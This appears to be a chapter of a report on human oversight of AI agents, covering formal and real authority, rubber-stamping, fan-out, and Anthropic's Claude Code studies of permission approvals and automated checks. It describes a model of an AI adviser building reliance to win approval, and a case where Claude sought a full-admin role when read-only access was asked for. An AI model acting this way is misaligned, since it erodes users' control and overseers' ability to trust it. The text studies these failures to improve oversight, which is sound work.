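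If Peng, the agents and Wiles are treated as equally indispensable, the Shapley value gives each of them a third, however many instructions Peng sent. Considering what each party determined is more informative. Wiles and other mathematicians supplied the main ideas, and Buzzard said that the formal version "adds nothing" to them. The agents worked out how to express those ideas in Lean and filled in the steps that human readers can skip. Peng and the rest of the team determined which theorem the agents proved, how they coordinated and what counted as a proof. With a different target, the agents would have produced something else. On the same platform, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalised Vinogradov's Three Primes Theorem in three days.

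In a later experiment, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave the theorem to 1,000 agents running a newer model, without a researcher's steering or Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the agents finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the August team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. This shows that a team of agents can now do without a researcher's advice on priorities, but not that the August team could have. The new agents had a better model, and they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved. People had also made one agent the leader and the other 999 its helpers. Part of the credit for the second proof therefore belongs to the August agents, and to Peng for directing them.

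## When is a high-level choice real control, and when is it a formality?

The director of the benefits agency has the right to choose its system, but that right gives the director little control if they sign whatever the technical staff recommend. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but often have little real authority over them.

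In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike at first. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects would bring them. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Some projects would be very bad for one or the other, so neither would pick one blindly. That leaves three possibilities:

- With probability E, the superior is informed and picks the project they like best.
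- With probability (1 − E)e, only the subordinate is informed. The subordinate proposes their own favourite, and the superior approves it because it is better on average than doing nothing.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

The subordinate's real authority is therefore (1 − E)e, even though the superior always has the last word. An uninformed superior is rubber-stamping, which means approving whatever the subordinate proposes, regardless of its content. This can be sensible, since a superior who insisted on a different project might pick a much worse one.

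A superior with more subordinates has less attention for each of them. The subordinates then have more reason to investigate, because the superior is less likely to overrule what they propose. For example, suppose a superior and a subordinate like the same project best half the time, and each extra bit of certainty takes steadily more effort. If both are informed half the time when there is one subordinate, the model gives these results for each subordinate's project:

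| | One subordinate | Two subordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Superior is informed and decides, E | 50% | 20% |
| Subordinate is informed, e | 50% | 80% |
| Subordinate has real authority, (1 − E)e | 25% | 64% |
| Nothing happens | 25% | 16% |
| Superior's favourite project goes ahead | 62.5% | 52% |

Overload cuts the superior's share of decisions from 50 to 20 percent. But the superior still gets their favourite project about half the time, because the subordinate often likes it too. Someone who only counted satisfactory results would hardly notice the loss of control.

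Some overload can be useful. Aghion and Tirole show that the best-run firm in their model always gives superiors more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because this makes a promise not to interfere believable. But an AI delegate may not work harder just because nobody is checking. If e stayed at 50 percent, a superior with two delegates would be informed 25 percent of the time, and each delegate would have real authority 37.5 percent of the time.

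Urgency has a similar effect to overload, because a superior with little time checks only briefly before approving. Subordinates can also keep a superior uninformed. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding information that would make the superior's investigation easier.

### Approving someone else's proposal

Even a fully informed approver may have little say over the outcome. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes in which people can only accept or reject a budget that an official proposes. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official doesn't control. Oregon law based that level for school districts on their 1916 spending, plus 6 percent a year.

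Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 50, the fallback is 20, and the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The fallback is 30 away from the ideal, so the voter prefers any budget between 20 and 80 to the fallback. An official who wants the largest possible budget can propose 79, and the voter will accept it because it is only 29 away from the ideal.

A worse fallback helps the official. With a fallback of 0, the official could get 99, but with a fallback of 40, they could get at most 59. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if officials can raise some money without asking them, because officials then can't threaten voters with no service at all.

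Someone with only a veto can therefore limit the outcome but not choose it. The director is in the same position as the voter if the staff present only system A and the alternative is an old system about to fail. Letting a second team make its own proposal would help, because that team could offer something closer to what the director wants. The person who draws up the options can also have great power over groups. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling the agenda alone is sometimes enough to control a committee's decision.

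The veto protects the voter only if they can tell that a proposal is worse than the fallback. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) gives two conditions, either of which is enough to keep an approver from ending up worse off than under the existing policy. Either the approver knows enough to compare the proposal with that policy, or the proposal that is best for the delegate is also best for the approver. If neither holds, the voter might accept a budget of 95, believing it was 60.

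An approver doesn't need to be an expert to satisfy the first condition. Lupia and McCubbins show that an approver can learn from someone who shares their interests, gives up something of value to make the claim, faces a penalty for lying, or expects others to check the claim. Suppose an adviser would gain $8 if the approver accepted harmful plan X and $13 if they accepted harmful plan Y. A $10 penalty for lying would stop the adviser from lying about X but not about Y.

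### What silence can mean

An overseer who rarely refuses anything may not be paying attention, or may have a delegate who already knows what they would refuse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior overrules a proposal only if they are informed and disagree with it. In the example with two subordinates, the superior is informed 20 percent of the time and disagrees with half of proposals, so they overrule 10 percent. A superior who is informed half the time but disagrees with only 20 percent of proposals would also overrule 10 percent. We therefore can't tell from the number of refusals which superior has more control. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect the superior to overrule, which lowers the number further.

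Political scientists have long debated whether the US Congress controls the agencies it oversees, since it rarely holds hearings on them. Many observers concluded that the agencies were out of control. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, pointed out that hearings could also be rare because Congress is in control. An agency that fears for its budget and its leaders' jobs may do what Congress wants without a hearing.

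Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested the theories by checking whether the Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases changed with the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those views with a liberal campaign group's ratings of senators, which correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on the commission. Between 1964 and 1976, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a new law on honest lending, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses, when the subcommittee was more favourable to consumer activism.

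After the 1976 election, nearly the whole subcommittee changed, and between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26. In 1979, senators held hearings and accused the commission of running wild. Weingast and Moran argue that the commission had been doing what the previous subcommittee wanted and hadn't yet adjusted to the new one. This is better evidence than the number of hearings, but it doesn't prove that the senators caused the changes at the commission. Senators weren't assigned to the subcommittee at random, and national support for consumer protection could have influenced both them and the commission.

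Legislators can also rely on other people to watch an agency. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) called this "fire alarm" oversight and contrasted it with "police patrols". Legislators on patrol look for trouble themselves, while those who rely on alarms wait for affected groups to complain (McCubbins, *Abdication or Delegation?*). Alarms save legislators time and draw their attention to problems that matter to voters.

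But fire alarms work only if the people affected know that something is wrong and have the means to complain. McCubbins acknowledges that large, scattered groups often don't take part. An applicant refused by system A may never learn that system B would have paid them. Legislators may also be unable to respond to an alarm. Overturning an agency's decision usually requires both chambers of Congress and the president to agree, so an agency with the support of one of the three can sometimes ignore the other two.

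The political scientist Terry Moe, who published a critique of the theory of congressional control in 1987, thought the theory explained too little. Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, quote his remark that such control "may make legislators happy" but doesn't necessarily explain why agencies behave as they do. Legislators can like what an agency does without having caused it. Whittington and Carpenter add a third possible reason for Congress's silence, which they call acquiescence. Congress may give way because presidents and officials have power of their own, not because it willingly handed over its authority or got what it wanted.

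More recent work supports parts of both theories. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. The threat of a hearing is therefore real, but agencies don't always obey in advance, since hearings would then have nothing left to change. Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office* warns that Congress has largely stopped doing routine patrols and risks losing power to the executive.

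### When the adviser shapes the choice

The voter who accepts a budget of 79 at least decides independently whether to accept it. In August 2026, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled a person who is always free to ignore an AI adviser but gradually comes to rely on it. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes from round to round:

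next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how much the adviser's latest message adds to it. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, which rises with ε because people who rely on an adviser question it less. In each round, the adviser can send either the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that builds some.

In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units. The first such message raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts 5 percent less than the one before.

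1. In a session of 15 rounds, the first message has 14 rounds in which to pay off. It brings in 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097 units, which is less than it cost.
2. In a session of 16 rounds, the extra round raises the total to 0.102, so the message is worth sending.

The person in the example values only one of two tasks and always chooses it when acting alone, but both of the adviser's main messages recommend the other. An adviser that maximises approval would never build reliance in 15-round sessions but would do so in 16-round ones. If the relationship had no end, it would send 64 reliance-building messages in a row and stop when the person was following its advice about 47 percent of the time. By then, the person would do the task they value only about 53 percent of the time, although they could have ignored every message.

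Oberman's main result is that checking an adviser's influence once, at launch, doesn't limit how much it can gain later. In the example, a patient enough adviser can bring the loss as close to total as you like from any starting level of reliance below 100 percent. The adviser would also pass a check on every message, because no message can have more influence than the person's current reliance allows.

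A fixed cap on ε limits how much more the person can lose, but it doesn't undo past harm. Wiping the adviser's memory of the relationship and resetting reliance to zero often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance, but this may not help users who already trust the adviser when a session starts. Session length is a powerful high-level choice in this model, because changing it from 16 rounds to 15 changes the adviser's best strategy in every conversation.

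These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the person either obeys the advice or ignores it completely, whereas a real driver who hears "turn left" might guess that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. The adviser can change how often the person obeys but not what they want. The person's ability to manage alone never declines, and no one else offers a second opinion. Oberman also assumes that approval rises with reliance, and the proof that reliance reduces a person's power requires an adviser that can recommend anything the person could do. The model gives a good reason to monitor reliance over time, but it doesn't show how much reliance real assistants create.

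### Planting faults

An online forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, suggests detecting rubber-stamping by sending overseers examples they should flag and checking whether they do. The share they catch is a rough estimate of E, which makes it possible to interpret a low number of refusals.

Suppose an overseer refuses 10 percent of ordinary proposals. If they catch only 20 percent of planted faults, about 50 in every 100 ordinary proposals are probably faulty, and 40 of those get through. If they catch 90 percent, only about 11 in every 100 are faulty, and about 1 of those gets through. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones and that the overseer never refuses a sound proposal.

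Testers also need to include sound proposals. An overseer who rejects 80 percent of proposals regardless of their content will still catch about 80 percent of the faults. The number of planted faults matters too. If an overseer misses all 20, their true catch rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

A comment on the post points out that this kind of test will focus on failures that testers expect and can easily construct. The test also misses institutional reasons for doing nothing. An overseer may notice a fault but keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to an organisation that takes months to respond. Testers should therefore follow each planted fault until somebody stops the action, and record how long that takes. Even then, they would learn only about the veto, and a voter who rejects every budget above 80 may still never get one near 50.

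### Changing the instruction

Another test is to give the delegate a different instruction and see whether the outcomes change. Weingast and Moran's study is a version of this test in which the changes came from elections. The benefits agency could run a cleaner version by randomly assigning a strict or a lenient instruction to each of last year's applications and comparing the system's decisions. If the results were the same under both, the director's instruction would be a formality.

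A delegate can respond to a person's instruction without giving them what they want. If the voter's ideal budget rises from 50 to 60, the official can raise the proposal from 79 to 99. The outcome moves twice as far as the voter's ideal but is still only slightly better for the voter than the fallback. Testers should therefore also measure how close the outcome comes to the person's goal. A delegate that recognises a trial might follow instructions only while the trial lasts.

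This test also misses influence over the instruction itself. A system might faithfully carry out an instruction that an AI adviser persuaded the director to give. Testers can detect this influence by varying the advice at random, using old or invented cases so that bad recommendations harm nobody. Suppose people choose option A 90 percent of the time when the adviser recommends it and 60 percent of the time when the adviser recommends B. In Oberman's model, the difference of 30 percentage points is ε. Repeating the test every few months would show whether reliance was growing.

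Relying heavily on advice can be reasonable if the advice is good. It is more worrying if people follow bad recommendations as often as good ones, so testers should measure the two rates separately.

### Reversing the choice

A director who can't undo a choice has little control after making it. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which a subordinate can start a project without permission and the superior can stop it later at a cost. The superior does so only if letting the project continue would cost them more.

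Suppose switching from system A back to system B would cost the agency 30 million euros. The director would then tolerate up to 30 million euros of unwanted spending, even though they had the right to switch at any time. If switching cost 300 million, it would never be worthwhile on financial grounds, because spending under the two systems differs by only 200 million. The director would still have formal authority over the system but almost no real authority.

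The agency can measure how hard it is to switch by moving a small part of its work back to system B for a week and recording the expense, delays and errors. It should also check how many people have to agree to the switch, since one person who can block it may be enough to keep system A running.

A successful drill shows that the agency can change future decisions, but not that it can repair the harm from earlier ones. People who went without money for a year may already have lost their homes. The drill also can't show whether anyone would notice that a reversal was necessary or be willing to order one.

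A superior who never uses an easy way to reverse decisions may be holding back deliberately. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior may leave minor matters alone to encourage initiative, which differs from rubber-stamping because the superior knows what they are allowing. Planting both minor and serious faults can help distinguish the two, since a superior who is deliberately holding back will still stop the serious ones.

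## How well do people supervise, and how do they divide decisions with AI agents?

A supervisor can stop only the mistakes they notice, and people tend to notice less when a machine is doing the work. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested people on a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that advises on decisions. After the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive thinking when the system worked things out for them. How much control people kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

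Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, cite a 1987 airliner crash at Detroit that killed all but one of the people on board. The crew hadn't set the wings correctly for take-off, and the automatic system they were relying on to warn them had failed.

In Kaber and Endsley's own experiment, 30 students had to clear targets from a screen before the targets reached the centre. There were ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In some trials the automation failed three times, and the students had to work by hand for a minute. When they had been lining up targets in advance for the computer, they recovered more slowly and then cleared fewer targets. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were concentrating on later targets and paid too little attention to the present. This is a concern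 for supervisory control, because planning ahead is a supervisor's main job.

Other results favoured automation. Students missed the most targets when they did everything by hand. When the researchers froze the screen and asked questions, students understood their priorities and progress better if the computer chose the strategy or helped to choose it, apparently because they had less to do. So supervisors can lose track when they have too much to do, as well as when they have too little.

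### How many machines can one person run?

How busy a supervisor is depends partly on how many machines they run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. A common version of their formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The operator spends a minute on each of ten robots and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

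Olsen and Goodrich describe fan-out as leverage on human attention. It differs from leverage per bit because it counts the machines kept busy and doesn't measure what their work changes. A designer can raise fan-out by making robots slower, since a slow robot takes longer to run into trouble.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots one person could use at once, using simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Each participant had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were moving on average. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, bouncing robots tried to get around it, and planning robots looked ahead for a path.

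| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% of the maze blocked | Fan-out with 22% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out was higher with better robots and in an easier maze. Olsen and Wood could not directly time the thinking behind each command, so they estimated this effort by dividing the average time a robot stayed active by the fan-out. For planning robots in the easier maze, the result was 24.18/9.09, or about 2.7. All three types of robot had the same controls, so the effort per command should have been about the same for each. The differences between them were not statistically significant in either of these mazes, which supports the formula, although the effort was calculated from fan-out rather than measured separately.

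Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by leaving robots alone until they got stuck. The figures were too high because participants saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early, or didn't trust them with distant goals. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. It finds that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage. In the example above, an operator who returned to each robot after four minutes instead of nine could run only five robots.

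The simple formula also assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time it spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of two minutes, the fan-out of 10 falls to 9/3 + 1 = 4.

They tested this with 12 people who each supervised four simulated military drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones a person could handle by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the type of automation. Drones waited 35 seconds on average because the operator was busy with another drone, but 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem.

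At the highest level of automation, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Even at this level, waiting lowered predicted capacity by 36 percent. At the next level down, the computer flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed current problems, much like the students who lined up targets in advance. Only three people used each type of automation, so the differences between types are uncertain. The finding that most of the waiting came from not noticing is firmer because it held under both light and heavy workloads.

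### Calling plays

A supervisor can save time by giving instructions that each cover several actions. For example, a sports coach can call out the name of a play, and the players already know who should run where. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested this approach in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against a team of the same size.

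Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes the commands participants could give. At the most detailed level, they gave a robot a destination. One level up, they could use three plays, which made robots defend in a circle, attack in a circle or patrol the border. "Superplays" combined several plays into an attack, a defence or a mixture of the two. Some interfaces allowed only one kind of command, while others let participants switch between kinds or choose how many robots a command applied to.

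In the first experiment, being able to call plays helped participants win more often and faster when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, they did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although this was slightly more work. The third compared eight interfaces, and participants did better with the flexible ones when they had four robots but not when they had eight.

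This result is a useful check on measuring influence by counting options. The most flexible interface offered every kind of command, while choosing one of three superplays carries at most 1.6 bits. The extra options can't have lowered the participants' empowerment, but with eight robots they no longer improved the results. Furukawa's explanation is that choosing among more options takes effort that people can't spare while watching eight robots. Participants did report a higher workload with eight robots. Furukawa's simulation of the operators produced a similar pattern of workload, but it started from the assumptions that more options slow decisions and that eight robots need more interventions. It therefore shows only that the explanation is consistent with the results.

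Plays clearly reduced workload, since participants found the game harder when they could only set destinations. Giving people a few large commands and the option of manual control seems to have worked well as long as they had time to choose between them.

### Who decides what in a coding session

The laboratory experiments fixed both the task and the ways of delegating it, whereas people who use AI coding agents can decide how much to hand over. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

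To find out who decided what, Anthropic had an AI model go through each session in three steps:

1. List all the meaningful decisions in the session.
2. Sort them into planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, and execution decisions, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.
3. Assign each decision to either the user or Claude.

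Suppose a shop owner asks Claude for a program that merges monthly sales files and removes duplicate entries, and says the job is finished when the totals match the bank statements. The owner has made planning decisions. Claude might then pick the programming language and work out how to recognise duplicates, which are execution decisions.

On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and about 20 percent of the execution decisions. Each user message led to about ten actions by Claude, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four exchanges, so a few messages could direct around 40 actions.

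Claude took fewer actions per message when users made most of the execution decisions. It averaged about eight in sessions where users made more than 80 percent of those decisions, compared with about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions. These are different kinds of session, so the averages don't show what would happen if the same user handed over more of the planning.

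### What the 70 percent leaves out

The two percentages give every decision equal weight. Choosing what the program is for and choosing how to round the totals could each count as one planning decision, although a mistake about the purpose could make the whole program useless.

The percentages also depend on how finely the model divides the work. Suppose it lists 10 planning decisions, of which the user made 7, and 40 execution decisions, of which the user made 8. The user's share is then 70 percent of planning, 20 percent of execution and 30 percent overall. If the model had listed only 10 execution decisions and credited the user with 2, the planning and execution shares would stay the same, but the overall share would rise to 45 percent. Comparing the two shares is therefore safer than combining them.

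The model also has to assign each decision to either the user or Claude, even when both contributed. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that when Claude Code stops during a task, the most common reason, in 35 percent of cases, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who picks one has made a planning decision, but Claude wrote the options and the user may have had little say over them. If the model credits such choices to the user, the 70 percent figure overstates how much of the planning came from users.

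The results also depend on a model's reading of the transcript, which doesn't include what the user was thinking or what happened afterwards. Anthropic checked some of the model's other judgements against automatic records. For example, more than 90 percent of the sessions it classified as writing or changing code did contain code changes. Its classifications also agreed with those of a stronger model in most sessions. Judgements about who made a decision are harder to check because no automatic record shows that. Anthropic notes that people may not be able to label them reliably either, since sessions may be too long and complex.

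The study also covers only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with Claude. It excludes automated uses, which make up a substantial share of activity. If a program starts Claude every night, the person who set it up may have made a few choices weeks earlier and left all the day-to-day decisions to Claude. The 70 percent figure comes from people who were taking part in the work, so it can't be applied to those who delegate and leave.

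### Experts delegate more

The same study had a model rate each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. It measured expertise in the task, not in programming generally, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a script had to follow.

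A message from a novice typically led to 5 actions and about 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and about 3,200 words for an expert. Reading all of that output at 240 words a minute would take the novice two and a half minutes and the expert more than 13.

Much of this gap comes from other differences between the two groups. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41 percent more actions and 63 percent more output, compared with 140 percent and more than 430 percent in the raw data.

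Experts also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as a passed test or saved code. The following rates compare sessions that involved similar work in the same month.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
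| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. After running into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Programming experience mattered less. People in software-related jobs had a verified success in about 30 percent of their sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26 percent.

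These results suggest that people can delegate the details without losing control. The users who let Claude do the most per message also knew best what they wanted. But the comparison is partly circular, because the model rated expertise from the same transcript that showed how the session went. If a session goes badly and Claude keeps correcting the user, the user will look like a novice. Experts may also ask for more tests, and passing a test counts as evidence of success. To separate knowledge from luck, researchers would need to measure expertise before the session starts.

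### From approving to interrupting

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. During Anthropic's earlier study, published in February 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the work between a user's message and Claude's next stop) in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5 to about 9 percent.

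Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can stop Claude by refusing permission. Someone who has turned off permission requests has to watch and step in. Anthropic also notes that new users may not have changed the default setting yet, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Another possible reason is that the two groups contain different people. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was using Claude Code about five times a day and may have supervised differently from the beginning.

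Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the reasons are similar at every level of experience, experienced users interrupt to add information or correct Claude in about 3 turns out of 100. Usage records can't show how many mistakes they missed that called for an interruption.

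Claude also stopped to ask questions, more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Asking could reduce the kind of waiting that delayed Cummings and Mitchell's drones the most, because the user doesn't have to notice the problem first. But this works only if the agent detects when it needs help, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

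Agents still rarely work independently for long. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By the fan-out formula, someone who needs 45 seconds to check the result and write the next message can keep two agents busy if each works for 45 seconds. If each works for 45 minutes and needs five minutes of checking, one person can run ten. But a longer turn usually leaves more to check, and if checking takes 15 minutes, the number falls to four.

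The number of times a person intervenes is a poor measure of how well they are steering an agent, especially while the agent is improving. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Approving a step and approving a plan

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual users of Claude Code to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check reviews the actions instead and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. In October, Anthropic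 announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

Many users had already stopped approving every step. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

Those who still received requests almost always said yes. They rejected 3 percent of requests to carry out a single action. When Claude presented a plan for approval, they rejected 39 percent. The entropy formula turns these rates into a ceiling on the information in each decision:

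- for a single action, −0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 = 0.19 bits
- for a plan, −0.39 log₂ 0.39 − 0.61 log₂ 0.61 = 0.96 bits

The information an answer can carry about a proposal is limited by how uncertain the answer was beforehand. On average, one decision about a plan can therefore carry as much information as five decisions about single actions. These figures count only the yes or no, and a user who rejects a plan and explains what to change conveys much more.

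The actual amount of information could be far below the ceiling. If users rejected 39 percent of plans at random, the entropy would still be 0.96 bits, but their answers would have nothing to do with the plans. Users may also reject a plan for reasons other than a fault, such as having changed their minds or wanting to see an alternative.

A low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness either. If only 3 in 100 requests should be rejected, a perfect reviewer would reject 3 percent and also score 0.19 bits. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Rubber-stamping would produce much the same rejection rate, but planting faulty requests can show whether a reviewer is actually checking them.

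### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but had not been told which behaviour the researchers were measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

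The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed.

A human reviewer would have added almost nothing as a second check after the automated one. Together, the testers and the automated check stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the check caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to catch.

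Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue or habit is a likely explanation for the decline, although people with longer sessions may have differed in other ways. Neither can explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands even at the beginning. Asking people to approve fewer steps would therefore prevent only the failures that repetition causes.

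The test also helps interpret the 3 percent rejection rate. Suppose ordinary users catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and never reject anything else. For them to reject 3 percent of requests, 22 percent of all requests would have to be dangerous, which is hard to believe for a tool people use for hours a day. Most rejections must have other causes, such as preferring a different command. If so, even the 0.19 bits mostly reflect preferences rather than danger.

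The 13.6 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate for real work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and people might look more carefully when their own files are about to be deleted. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. A full comparison would count the safe commands that people and the automated check stop by mistake.

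Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own settings, and the two kinds of session may have involved different work or been flagged for different reasons.

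The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to live systems.

### A few plans or many steps

Suppose a session includes one plan and 40 requests to approve single actions. By these figures, the decision about the plan carries at most 0.96 bits, and the 40 smaller decisions together carry up to 7.8 bits, so approving every step scores higher. But Anthropic's test suggests that people who approve every step miss most of the dangerous ones, and that they miss them more often as requests accumulate.

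Rejecting a plan may also change all 40 steps, whereas if a user blocks one command, Claude will usually look for another way to do the same thing. This gives users a good reason to spend more time on the plan, and the rejection rates are consistent with them doing so.

People can safely stop approving individual steps only if something else checks them, because a good plan can still go wrong in a single step. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role that would have given full administrative control over the account. A person who approved the plan would have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault was in how Claude carried it out. An automated check caught the mismatch.

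There is much less evidence that people notice bad plans, which these studies did not test. The researchers planted dangerous commands only in requests for single actions, and the 39 percent rejection rate for plans doesn't show whether users reject the right ones. Someone who rejected 39 percent of plans at random would catch 39 percent of the faulty ones, nearly three times the testers' success rate with commands. To test whether people notice bad plans, an experiment would have to mix faulty plans with sound ones and measure how much more often people reject the faulty ones.

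It would also have to vary the number of plans. A person running one agent might read two plans in an afternoon, but a person running ten could face 20. If attention to plans falls the way attention to commands did, people who delegate more work would eventually approve plans out of habit too. Parasuraman and colleagues' result with eight robots gives reason to expect such a limit, though their participants chose plays rather than reviewing proposals.

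Planting faults in plans is harder than planting dangerous commands, because a plan can be safe and still be wrong for the person who asked for it. Anyone who knows the commands can recognise one that deletes a database, so the researchers could use test projects that meant nothing to the testers. To test plans fairly, researchers would need people working on projects they care about, and would have to record what those people wanted before showing them the plan.

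## Do choices of leader, system or objective change outcomes in practice?

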